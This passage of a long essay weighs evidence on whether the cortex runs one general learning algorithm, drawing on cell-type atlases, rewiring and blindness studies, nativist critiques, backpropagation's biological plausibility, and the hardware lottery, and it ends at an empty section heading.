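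Byrnes can therefore describe the early tuning as learned, since he allows that retinal waves might serve as artificial training data. But this makes his hypothesis less distinctive. If the body generates activity that trains the visual cortex on edges before the eyes open, evolution has still influenced what the cortex learns, though not through preset connections. The reader also doubts that tissue has a starting state if it is active while still forming its connections.

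Byrnes's confidence comes mainly from years of trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and less from the evidence on newborns or granule cells. He says that a wrong assumption would probably have led him to a dead end quickly, and that the work has instead gone very well. Other people can read his explanations, but it is hard to judge how easily a different assumption would have produced equally good ones. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, describes the theory in Asterisk as "far from validated in its details".

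### Counting cell types

More recent evidence comes from counting the types of neurons in each part of the brain. Different types of cells use different genes, and researchers can tell which genes a cell is using by reading its RNA, which the cell copies from active genes. In 2023 researchers published four atlases of the whole mouse brain, using such methods to sort neurons into thousands of types and map where each type occurs.

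Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of cell types in each brain region with neuron counts from a separate project, the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain) have the greatest variety of types. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types, mostly varying in their proportions. In the brainstem and hypothalamus, most of the small clusters of neurons have their own types.

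Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have more cell types than researchers at the Allen Institute found. Richard Masland, who had studied the dozens of cell types in the retina, estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000. The Allen Institute's *A comprehensive 'parts list' of the brain built from its components* (2018) reports 133.

Chen and Macosko describe the relation between neurons and types with a power law:

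T = c × Nᵃ

Here N is the number of neurons, T is the number of types and c is a constant. Types increase more slowly than neurons if the exponent a is below one, and faster if it is above one. Chen and Macosko put the exponent below one for the learning subsystem and above one for the steering subsystem. Suppose, for illustration, that the values were 0.5 and 1.2. Ten times as many neurons would then mean about three times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

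They conclude that the two subsystems grow in different ways. The cortex grows by copying, much as an engineer can enlarge a network by adding layers without rewriting the code. Evolution doubled the size of the human cortex relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly by making the cells that produce neurons multiply more. The steering subsystem grows by adding new types, because each innate behaviour is a separate problem. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

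In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone says that innate behaviours need their own types of cell because some neurons have to connect to particular partners without any learning. The most likely way to arrange this is for the cells to carry different proteins, so that a synapse forms when the right two meet, and cells with different proteins are different types. Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, writes in *Cell types* that he used to regard cell types as an "implementation detail" but now sees them as a useful way to think about innate behaviours and rewards.

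### From few cell types to a general learner

We can't infer which algorithm a brain region runs, or how general it is, from its growth by copying a few cell types. If the cortex is a general learner, it should need few cell types, because experience would supply the content and it wouldn't need special cells for faces or music. But the liver also consists largely of copies of a few kinds of cell, and nobody thinks it learns about the world. Chen and Macosko themselves call the cortex, striatum and cerebellum functionally distinct, although all three follow the same pattern of growth by copying.

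Innate knowledge could also be in the wiring. Marblestone allowed, in the same answer to Patel, that evolution might use special wiring rules instead of special cell types. Such rules could produce different circuits in different cortical areas from the same cell types. If every patch of cortex carries several innate programmes, as in the stem-cell alternative that Zhu considered, cell types should be much the same everywhere. A low total number of cell types is evidence against that alternative only if each programme needs its own cell types.

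A cell's type also does not determine what it does. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* notes that researchers used to identify neurons by the one thing they responded to, such as the animal's location or speed. Many neurons represent several things, depending on the context. This fits the view that learning determines much of what cortical cells do, but it also makes a list of cell types a poor guide to what the cells compute together.

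The counts also don't establish the conclusion about growth, because the atlases describe one species at one stage of evolution. Comparisons between species are more relevant. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. These figures show that the learning subsystem's share of the brain varies between animals, but not that it expanded without new cell types. Chen and Macosko say that the number of types in the cortex and cerebellum has stayed similar over evolutionary time, which supports the argument more directly.

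The evidence for innate circuits in the steering subsystem is stronger. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells there can cause thirst, itching or nausea. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (2026), a study of fruit flies, describes the vertebrate hypothalamus and the insect cerebrum as regions where complex sets of cell types form purpose-built circuits for motivated behaviour. Still, Marblestone told Patel that researchers don't know how all the cell types in these regions connect or exactly what they do. Some are probably for reflexes such as swallowing and have little to do with goals. The thalamus is hard to classify because it has many cell types, yet Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning.

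This evidence comes from RNA in mouse cells. It therefore gives premise 2, the claim that the cortex runs roughly one algorithm, some support that does not depend on any likeness between brains and machines. It mainly supports a shared architecture, since cell types reveal little about how experience changes synapses. The interpretation is less independent than the data, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, and they fitted their power laws to brain regions they had grouped according to that idea.

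## The case that cortical areas are suited to particular computations

Many critics of cortical uniformity believe that areas of the cortex compute different things even when they contain the same types of cell. On their view, each area is suited from the start to a certain kind of computation. An area that loses its usual sense continues that computation on whatever other input it gets. The rewired ferrets and the Braille readers would then be poor evidence for a general learner, because the new signals reached tissue that was already suited to processing them.

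The philosophers Laurence and Margolis, who are nativists, argue that cortical areas are suited to particular computations. Nativists think that much of the mind develops from innate structures specialised for particular subjects, such as faces, numbers or other people's thoughts, whereas empiricists think it develops from a few general-purpose systems. Both sides accept that people learn a great deal and that something innate makes learning possible. Laurence and Margolis made their case about plasticity in 2015 and defended nativism again in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), where they call it rationalism.

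### One small patch of sensory cortex

Laurence and Margolis object, as the psychologist Steven Pinker had in 2002, that the ferret experiments involved one small area and are weak evidence about the rest of the brain. Even if the areas for hearing and sight could swap functions, the areas for reasoning or language might still be specialized. Some empiricists reply that sensation is the most basic thing the cortex does, so if sensory areas are flexible, the others should be too. Laurence and Margolis answer that sensory areas come first only in the sense that signals from outside reach them first. It doesn't follow that an infant's reasoning areas develop out of its sensory ones, and whether they do is part of what empiricists and nativists disagree about.

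The rewiring also did not extend to the many areas that V1 normally supplies, which process an object's location, speed and shape. According to Laurence and Margolis, none of this structure appeared in the rewired auditory cortex, and its overall wiring hardly changed. That is too strong for A1 itself, where the horizontal fibres shifted a long way towards the visual pattern, but it may well be right about the connections between A1 and other areas. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that input shapes everything about the cortex, though less so for Byrnes, who takes the large-scale wiring to be innate anyway.

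To explain how A1 could use signals from the eye if it kept its auditory connections, Pinker built on Sur's own suggestion that hearing and sight need some of the same operations. The brain may treat sounds of different pitch somewhat as it treats objects in different places, and a sharp change in pitch somewhat as it treats a movement.

The ferret experiments don't show whether this is right, since A1 should process visual input fairly well on either view. A better experiment would send the eye's signals to an area whose normal function is quite unlike vision, such as the prefrontal cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, noted that nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt, and took this as indirect evidence that cortical areas are not generally interchangeable. This evidence is weak because we don't know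 how many people tried. The surgery also relies on chemical signals that guide growing fibres, and the visual and auditory areas share some of these. Fibres from the eye might therefore fail to connect properly with the prefrontal cortex even if the tissue there could learn to process visual input.

### Locating sounds with the visual cortex

Laurence and Margolis treat early blindness as a rewiring experiment without surgery, in which parts of the visual cortex receive input from sound or touch instead of sight. They collect studies in which these areas seem to keep their original functions. If the cortex were equally suited to any function, these areas should take on new ones.

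In one of these, Renier and colleagues (2010) scanned people who had been blind from birth or by their second year and had no memory of seeing. The participants heard piano chords that varied in type and location. They judged whether successive sounds were the same chord in one condition, and whether they came from the same place in the other. The right middle occipital gyrus is a part of the visual cortex that helps sighted people see where things are. Its front part was more active when participants judged location than when they judged chord type. In a touch task, it was also more active when they identified which finger the experimenters had stimulated than when they identified the kind of stimulation.

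Both tasks used sounds, so a general increase in the response to sound can't explain the result. Sighted people did not show the effect with sound or touch while blindfolded, but they did show it in a similar task with pictures. So the area apparently took on new senses but still processed location. *How Does Experience Modulate Auditory Spatial Processing in Individuals with Blindness?* cites a similar finding by Collignon and colleagues, who compared judgements of a sound's position with judgements of its pitch.

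Other areas follow the same pattern. A region that normally responds to the direction of visual motion responds in blind people to sounds that move left or right. Lower in the visual cortex, sighted people have separate zones for animals and for manufactured objects. Mahon and colleagues found the same arrangement in people born blind when they heard the names of things and judged their size. Laurence and Margolis conclude that areas are innately organised for particular computations, and that the visual cortex normally receives its input from sight only because sight is the best source of information for the computations done there.

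A general learner could produce the same result, however, if its long-range connections were innate. The middle occipital gyrus might, for example, send its output to areas that guide reaching and turning the head, which depend much more on where things are than on which chord is playing. A learning algorithm that adjusted the gyrus to suit those areas would extract location from sight in a sighted person and from sound in a blind one, without any innate circuit for location. On this account, genes limit which areas connect to each other, but the areas don't differ innately in how they compute or learn.

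Some of Laurence and Margolis's own evidence fits this reply. They describe mice that Verhage and colleagues altered so that their neurons could not release chemical signals to one another. At birth, the animals' cortex had its normal layers, and the main fibre pathways ran to the right places. This is strong evidence that the brain can lay out its main wiring without experience, but it doesn't show what each area would have computed.

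Researchers who study preserved function often explain it by both factors. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which local circuits favour certain features, such as shape or motion, and existing connections link each area to networks that need those features. Brain scans of blind people can't separate the two factors, because an area that keeps its function has normally kept its position in the wiring as well.

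Some spatial responses also seem to depend on visual experience. *Stronger responses in the visual cortex of sighted compared to blind individuals* reports recordings from electrodes on the scalp while people judged the positions of sounds. The back of the brain showed an early response to where a sound came from, which was strong in sighted people and much weaker in blind people. The researchers suspect that sighted people fit sounds into a map they have built through vision.

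### Latent capacities

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer go further in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), arguing that the cortex does not reorganise at all. They define reorganisation as an area receiving a new input, performing a computation on it that the area does not perform in an ordinary animal, and thereby contributing to behaviour. They accept that connections strengthen and weaken. *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), a summary from Makin's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, reports that they re-examined ten seminal studies and found that the brain was using "latent capacities that have been present since birth".

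They explain the changes by two ordinary processes. Many areas already receive weak signals from more than one source. When the main source stops sending signals, cells can become more sensitive, which restores their usual level of activity and strengthens their response to the weak signals. Connections between cells that are active together also grow stronger. An area may then appear to have switched to another sense when it has only become more responsive to an input it always had.

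Their clearest example comes from mice. Each whisker has its own small block of cells in the cortex for touch, but the neighbouring blocks also contain a few cells that respond to it. Zeiger and colleagues destroyed one whisker's block. The number of cells in the neighbouring blocks that responded to that whisker did not increase, as it should have if those blocks had taken over the lost block's function. The cells that already responded to the whisker became more active, but only after the experimenters plucked all the others, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

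Makin and Krakauer take the ferret study more seriously than most of the other studies they discuss. They accept that A1 received a new input, though only through surgery, and that its orientation map was a new kind of response. But the behavioural test required only detection, which A1 already does for sound. They add that A1 and the primary visual cortex have a similar basic circuit, in which signals from the thalamus arrive in layer 4, loops between cells amplify them, and neighbouring cells inhibit one another. They therefore see the result as a general computation applied to a new input, and they leave open what would have happened if the input had been sent to the prefrontal cortex.

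This is a fair reading of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain the orientation map. Normal auditory cortex has no orientation domains, so the tissue was processing its input in a new way, even if nobody showed that the animal used the map. The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, which seems to require more than detecting a light. By Makin and Krakauer's own criteria, the ferret experiments leave reorganisation unproven but don't rule it out.

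Cats deaf from birth provide a test without surgical rewiring. Lomber and colleagues gave three deaf and three hearing cats a large set of visual tasks. The deaf cats did better at only two, locating things far out to the side and detecting motion. The researchers then cooled small parts of the auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating things by sight. Cooling a different area removed their advantage at detecting motion. Cooling A1 made no significant difference to either. The sample is small, but the cooling provides causal evidence, which brain scans of blind people can't. It suggests that A1 does not take up vision without surgical rewiring, and that the areas that do take it up have functions similar to their usual ones.

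Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even in the first weeks of life. They point out that babies who have a stroke around birth often have lifelong disabilities, although the brain should be at its most flexible then. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose the language areas on the left side of the brain speak normally using the matching areas on the right, but those areas already take part in language in most people.

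Laurence and Margolis describe two patients who support the same point. A boy known as EB lost his left hemisphere to surgery at two and a half. By 14 his language was close to normal, and scans showed that he used areas of the right hemisphere that mirrored the usual language areas on the left. Another boy, Adam, suffered damage to both sides of his brain when he was a day old, so he had no intact mirror area to use instead. At 16 he knew about as much as other people about manufactured objects, but he answered questions about living things no better than chance and could not recognise faces. If any healthy patch of cortex could learn about living things, 16 years should have been enough. However, the healthy patches may have lacked the right connections, and two patients are limited evidence.

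The idea of a latent capacity is convincing when researchers can find the capacity in ordinary brains. For instance, Mattioni and colleagues could tell which category of sound sighted people were hearing from activity in their visual cortex, though less well than in blind people. The idea is less convincing when researchers can't find the capacity, as in the middle occipital gyrus, which showed no preference for location when Renier's blindfolded sighted participants heard sounds. One can say that the capacity was masked rather than absent, but by that reasoning almost any new function could count as an old one that had gone unnoticed.

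### Grammar and arithmetic in the visual cortex

This position is hardest to reconcile with evidence from tasks that have little in common with seeing. In *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017), Marina Bedny argues that at birth an area of human cortex could take on a wide range of unrelated functions. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to the grammatical structure of spoken sentences and to the difficulty of equations. Processing grammar is hard to explain as the usual visual computation applied to a new input.

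Makin and Krakauer reply that the experiments on such complex tasks have too many other possible explanations, and that most changes in blind people occur in higher visual areas rather than V1. They also doubt the magnetic-pulse study of Braille readers. Pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area for the reading hand, which would be surprising if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Pulses later applied to the same region interfered with understanding words, so the disruption to reading may not have involved touch. Pulses also affect tissue beyond the target. These are good reasons to doubt that V1 became a touch area, but the result with words is also a problem for Makin and Krakauer because it suggests that the region contributes to language.

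Bedny and two colleagues have since restated their view in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024). Xiao and colleagues reply most directly to Makin and Krakauer. They accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they don't think stronger existing inputs can explain responses that depend on the task or its difficulty. The visual cortex of people born blind responds more to meaningful words and to sentences with complex grammar, and those with stronger responses do better on grammar tests. Language, memory and tasks that need self-control activate partly different regions. Several of these effects are weaker in people who lost their sight as adults, as expected if the cortex is most flexible early in life.

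Xiao and colleagues do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. They use "functional reorganization" to mean changes in when an area becomes active and which other regions it works with. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that blindness changes what activates the visual cortex, but they disagree about whether it also changes the computation the visual cortex performs on its input.

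*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares scans of 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants, taken without a task. In sighted adults, activity in the visual cortex correlates more strongly with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex, while in blind adults the pattern is reversed. The secondary visual areas of infants are more like those of blind adults. So a link with the prefrontal cortex seems to be present early in everyone, and vision weakens it relative to the links with the hearing, touch and movement areas. Makin and Krakauer could say that the visual cortex of blind adults is therefore using an old input. But Bedny's view requires only that the same tissue can end up with different functions depending on which input dominates, even if none of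 the inputs is new.

V1's role may even vary from one blind person to another. In *Stable individual plasticity patterns in blindness*, researchers scanned eight people born blind several times over two years. V1's connections, measured by its shared activity with other areas, were distinctive and stable enough to identify each person. This would be surprising if innate computations tightly constrained V1's role, though shared activity doesn't reveal what V1 was computing.

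### A catalogue of computations

Even if the cortex can't repurpose its areas, they might all still run the same algorithm. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean challenge that idea in *The atoms of neural computation* (Science, 2014). They write that neuroscientists still did not agree on whether the cortex repeats a single circuit, nearly four decades after theorists proposed one. They think the cortex may instead contain a range of building blocks, somewhat like a microprocessor's basic instructions, and that different areas use different ones.

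Marcus and colleagues list ten kinds of computation and the circuits that might perform them. Some, such as adjusting sensitivity to the overall level of activity, may occur in many areas. Others seem to be limited to fewer areas. The visual system has to classify what it sees quickly, the prefrontal cortex has to hold information after its source has gone, and language and movement both require putting events in the right order.

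The item furthest from vision is variable binding, which means tying a role to whatever fills it for the moment. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to register that the dog is the subject, and must be able to put the cat in that role a second later. In one proposed mechanism, a pattern of activity across many cells represents each role and each word, and the circuit combines them by a kind of multiplication:

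subject ⊗ dog

The same connections would produce "subject ⊗ cat" if "cat" arrived instead. Other proposals use cells that fire in time with one another, or signals that specify where in the prefrontal cortex an item is stored. Marcus and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain has the precise connections the multiplication requires, and call the whole list a preliminary guess.

Measured differences between cortical areas provide stronger evidence. A typical cell in the prefrontal cortex has up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps on which it receives signals, as one in the primary visual areas. Cells in the frontal cortex are more likely to connect back to one another. When signals arrive in quick succession, some excitatory synapses there briefly strengthen, whereas most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken. In motor cortex, the main local pathway runs from layer 2 down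 to layer 5, while sensory areas also have strong pathways up from layer 4.

Marcus and colleagues expected cortical areas to differ in their fine wiring, so the later finding that areas share most of their cell types does not conflict with their argument. They suggested that chemical tags might guide the connections of some cells, while activity guides those of similar cells elsewhere. They thought this plausible but did not show that it happens.

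### One algorithm with different settings

Byrnes would treat such differences between cortical areas as settings of one algorithm, like a network's learning rate or objective. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he cites a count of 180 distinguishable areas, but predicts that a researcher who really understood how one works would be well on the way to understanding any other.

Many of the differences that Marcus and colleagues list do look like settings. The trouble is that a setting can decide what a circuit is able to do. Imagine a group of cells that feeds some of its activity back to itself:

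next activity = w × current activity + input

Here w is the strength of the feedback. If a brief input raises the activity to 1 and then stops, a w of 0.5 lets the activity fall to about 0.03 after five steps, so the group follows its input closely, as a sensory area should. If w is 1, the activity stays at 1, so the group retains a memory of the input. Real circuits are more complicated, but this is roughly how many theorists explain working memory in the prefrontal cortex, where cells connect back to one another more often than in sensory areas and activity lasts longer.

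Both sides could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the areas one algorithm or several. Whether experience can change the setting matters more. If the visual cortex can raise its w when it receives language instead of sight, then areas are close to interchangeable, given the right connections and enough time. If genes keep w near its usual value, each area would still be suited to particular computations, even if the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Byrnes allows for innate differences in settings, so he could accept much of the critics' case without giving up cortical uniformity.

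This also limits his argument from the gradual transition between three-layer and six-layer cortex. The transition is good evidence against wholly unrelated algorithms in neighbouring areas because, as he argues, two unrelated programs could not blend into each other and stay useful at every step. It is much weaker evidence against areas being good at different things, since w can rise smoothly from 0.5 to 1 across a sheet of tissue, with a filter at one end and a memory at the other.

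### Where a shared network should struggle

If hearing and sight need similar operations, it is not very surprising that one network architecture can handle both images and recorded sound. The critics' position makes a riskier prediction about modalities that need different operations. Compared with architectures designed for each task and given the same data and number of weights, a shared architecture should perform only slightly worse on images and sound, but fall furthest behind when one task depends on something the other rarely needs. A reasonable pair to test would be recognising a texture in a photograph and keeping track of who did what to whom in a long story.

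The loss could appear as a need for more examples or a larger network rather than as lower accuracy, because a general architecture can often learn an operation that nobody built into it. A transformer's attention step is also already close to information routing, one of the building blocks listed by Marcus and colleagues. If transformers do well on both kinds of task, that may be because every layer already contains several of these building blocks and training uses them differently for different inputs. A shared architecture would count against the critics only if it matched specialised ones of the same size, trained on the same data, in tasks that need operations its layers do not already provide.

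## The case that success in machines says little about brains

Even if a transformer and the cortex are both general learners, the transformer's ability could be poor evidence for the cortex's, because a machine's success at a task shows only that the task can be done in that machine's way. Some critics accept nearly everything that supporters of a single cortical algorithm say about networks, and object only to the inference from networks to brains. They point out that networks learn from far more data than people do, correct their errors by a method that neurons probably can't use, and owe part of their success to the chips they run on.

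### Two machines that play chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, using knowledge that its programmers had written in by hand. Two decades later DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Both programs could beat grandmasters, but that alone would not let someone infer how one chose its moves from how the other did. Kasparov presumably chose his in yet another way. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, credits Catherine Stinson with the general point that similar behavior alone gives no reason to think other facts about a model hold for the brain, because the two may reach the same result by different means.

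Comparing the insides of the two systems would help, but it is difficult. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Jaeho Seol, 2026) describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor while it ran three video games. The chip has about 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Disabling certain individual transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not another game. These transistors performed generic operations that one game happened to use and the other did not, but the same result in an animal would look like the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* circuit.

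Similar activity in a transformer and the language cortex does not establish that they share an algorithm. Nativists can make a similar mistake with lesion studies, where a part of the brain can look specialised while doing something quite general.

### How much a child hears

Nativists have long argued that children know more than they could have learned. As Cain explains in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, they reason that knowledge must be innate if it regularly appears before a child could have had the experience needed to learn it. Noam Chomsky used this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to explain how children acquire language. The argument was so influential that, according to Ramsey and Stich, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it might be the only important result in cognitive science so far.

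Psychologists have made similar arguments about physical objects. In a 1985 experiment that Cain describes, four-month-old babies watched a screen swing up from flat through a half-turn until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a block in its path. In one version, the screen hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the hidden block and the screen swung all the way over. The babies looked longer at the second version, as if they expected the block still to be there.

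Some people have argued by analogy that AI systems, like people, need innate knowledge. In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Long (2024) replies that the analogy fails because AI systems often have much more data than people do. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, they hear roughly 73 million in ten years. Buckner puts the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at more than 40 billion tokens, which is several hundred times as much.

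Long's reply defends AI against an argument about children, but the same gap also lets nativists accept what language models do without changing their view of people. A network that learns grammar from billions of words does not show that a child could learn it from millions without innate help. Margolis and Laurence maintain in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate* (2024) that the poverty of the stimulus is a reason to suppose that people have more innate structure.

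*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) goes further and concludes that the way language models learn is not relevant to how people learn. Models learn from an extremely rich supply of text, while people learn from a poor one and connect their words to what they see and feel. According to the paper, these differences indicate that the two rely on different abilities. The difference in the supply of text does not establish this, because one algorithm can learn from a lot of data or a little, and usually just learns less from a little. The difference in sensory experience is also smaller for networks that train on images and sound as well as text. And a child has years of sight, sound and touch to learn from, so the gap in total experience is smaller than the gap in words.

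Long also argues that evolution is a compelling case against the need for nativism in AI, presumably because it produced human minds without starting from any knowledge. But if a network's training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, we can infer little about a newborn's cortex from the network's random starting weights. The large amount of data that networks need would then be less surprising, but a trained network would be no evidence that a person learns all the same things in one lifetime.

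A similar problem affects what the AI researcher Rich Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", which is that general methods with a lot of data and computing power keep beating systems that rely on hand-coded knowledge. Long takes this as good evidence about the most practical way to build AI. But the evidence comes from a setting where data are plentiful, and built-in knowledge is most useful when data are scarce, as they are for a newborn.

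### Errors that travel backwards

Backpropagation, which corrects a transformer's weights, would be hard for neurons to carry out. Take a unit that sends its output to two units in the layer above, through weights of 2 and −1. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose the training program has found that the errors of the upper units are 0.3 and 0.1. The lower unit's error is then

2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.5

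The full formula also multiplies this by how strongly the lower unit's output responds to a small change in its input. The program uses the result to correct the weights leading into that unit, then repeats this for the layer below.

The calculation uses the weights 2 and −1 in the reverse direction. A computer can look them up, but synapses generally carry signals one way, so a brain would need separate feedback connections with matching strengths. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, note that biologists know of no mechanism that can directly copy the strength of one synapse to another. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

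Timing is another difficulty, because the error becomes available only after activity has passed through the whole network, and by then the lower cells may be responding to something else. In networks with internal loops, the standard method stores past activity and replays it in reverse. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that cortical neurons send spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses, while backpropagation needs quantities that change smoothly. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) objects that backpropagation separates learning from use, which brains probably do not do.

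For these reasons, most of the debate is about whether the brain does something close to backpropagation. The simplest proposal, feedback alignment, gives the feedback connections fixed random strengths. If these were 0.7 and 0.4 in the example, the lower unit would receive 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is too small but has the right sign. If the first strength were −0.7, the unit would receive −0.17 and its weights would change in the wrong direction. Surprisingly, the forward weights tend to align with the random feedback as the network learns. However, von Hünerbein and colleagues report that the method does poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks. Target propagation computes a target for each layer by running the network's operations approximately in reverse, as *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) describes.

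Von Hünerbein and colleagues favour models that make use of a neuron's dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. In several of these models, one part of the neuron uses signals from below to predict the cell's activity. Another part receives an error signal, which pushes the activity away from the prediction. Each synapse then changes as follows:

change in strength ∝ (actual activity − predicted activity) × incoming activity

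All these quantities are available inside the cell, so the synapse needs no information from elsewhere in the network. The models differ in where the error signal comes from. Nearby inhibitory cells might learn to imitate the area above, so that subtracting their signals from the real feedback leaves only the error. Separate cells might carry only errors. Or a neuron might encode its ordinary output in how often it fires, and the error in how often it fires in rapid bursts.

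Some of this has experimental support. For example, cells in the upper layers of visual, motor and auditory cortex seem to signal errors. If this holds up, it would be direct evidence that these areas share part of a learning mechanism, and better evidence for cortical uniformity than any result from a transformer. But nobody has confirmed that explicit error signals travel across several cortical areas, as some of the models require. Few experiments have recorded from dendrites and cell bodies at the same time during learning. The models also require feedback connections to match the strengths of the forward ones at least roughly, though there are proposals for how synapses could learn this.

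The models' performance is mixed too. Von Hünerbein and colleagues say one of them matches backpropagation without storing or replaying anything. Versions with bursts of realistic spikes have solved only small problems, while simplified versions without spikes can classify images. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet equals backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware.

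If the cortex closely approximates backpropagation, what transformers can learn is a fair guide to what the cortex could learn. If the cortex uses a weaker learning rule, a transformer might succeed where the cortex would need innate circuits. The cortex's rule could also be better, at least at learning from few examples. Nobody knows which of these is true, so the success of backpropagation is limited evidence about what the cortex can learn by itself.

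### The hardware lottery

Engineers working on text, images and audio may have all arrived at transformers partly because the design suits current computer chips, and not only because of something general about learning. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

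Seol applies this to the transformer. Engineers train large networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which multiply large grids of numbers efficiently, and most of a transformer's computation consists of such multiplication. This efficiency attracts investment and better software, which make transformers even cheaper to use. Seol concludes that their use across modalities shows "architectural convergence inside AI", not that language, vision and hearing require the same internal structure.

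Seol is an independent researcher whose paper draws on published work and adds no new experiments, but Seol is not the only source for the hardware explanation. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also warns that researchers could commit to transformers because those models suit the hardware, and neglect designs that might prove better in the long run, such as text diffusion models.

Seol's claims about the brain are less secure. Seol argues that cortical areas differ in their layers and cells because different functions need different structures, but accepts that anatomy doesn't reveal which algorithm an area runs. Byrnes could treat these differences, too, as settings of one algorithm. Seol then argues that the transformer works much like the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, because both link items and predict sequences. This is hard to reconcile with Seol's own warning against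 inferring how a system computes from similarities in performance.

The hardware lottery explains why engineers chose transformers over other designs, so the popularity of transformers is weak evidence that their design is especially good, and still weaker evidence that evolution would have found it. But it doesn't explain why transformers work, because a fast chip can't make a network recognise speech if the network can't learn to. Their success is therefore still good evidence that a general learner can do such tasks.

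The brain also has hardware constraints. Seol cites Peter Lennie's estimate that the brain does not have enough energy for all its neurons to fire rapidly at once, so it has to be selective about which ones are active. A GPU works best when it performs the same operation on everything. If hardware efficiency shapes both brains and networks, we should expect them to differ in many details even if both are general learners.

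### Buckner's moderate empiricism

Buckner accepts many of these differences. He calls today's networks "very partial models of intelligence" and notes that they have no bodies, childhoods or friends, and very little of the brain's chemistry. But he thinks deep learning still supports a moderate form of empiricism about human minds.

Critics such as Gary Marcus describe empiricism as the view that the mind starts with no innate knowledge and hardly any machinery beyond a rule for adjusting connections. Buckner replies that Locke and Hume denied innate ideas but assumed that people are born with faculties such as memory and imagination. In Buckner's version of empiricism, the mind forms its first simple concepts by transforming what the senses deliver, using operations that are not specific to any subject. The mind can have a lot of innate structure, as long as none of it is specific to subjects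 such as faces or biological categories.

In a 2017 debate, Marcus challenged Yann LeCun over convolutional networks, which LeCun had helped to develop. Such a network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately on the left and on the right. Marcus counted this design as innate knowledge. Buckner thinks it is compatible with empiricism because it is also useful for many other kinds of data with recurring patterns.

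Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2021), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, come to a different conclusion. They trace a line from the mid-twentieth-century behaviourists, who explained learning by stimulus and reward, to deep learning. They argue that empiricists keep having to add prior structure to make their theories work. The philosopher W. V. Quine, for example, came to rely on shared human standards of similarity, and engineers have to set many features of a network before training. Childers and colleagues expected that machines would need hybrid designs, partly inspired by Kant, to reach the human level. Transformers have since improved greatly without being redesigned in this way. Buckner answers the philosophical objection by arguing that prior structure is a problem for empiricists only if it is specific to a subject area.

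According to Buckner, neural networks can support empiricism in a weaker and a stronger way. At a minimum, they prove that a system without innate concepts can extract certain kinds of knowledge from certain kinds of data, which refutes arguments that such learning is impossible in principle. To support the stronger claim that people actually learn this way, researchers would have to show that the features that let a network solve a problem correspond to real features of the brain. A network can meet this requirement while leaving out most of the brain's details, just as a model of the heart as a pump can explain how blood circulates.

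The weaker claim is well supported, but the stronger one has to be argued case by case. The differences in data and learning rule make it harder to defend for language than for early vision, where researchers based convolutional networks on studies of the visual cortex.

Even if Buckner is right, the cortex need not run a single algorithm. He recommends building AI from several modules for faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, each with its own wiring or learning algorithm. A brain built this way would have no innate concepts, but it still would not be uniform.

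### A calculation with invented numbers

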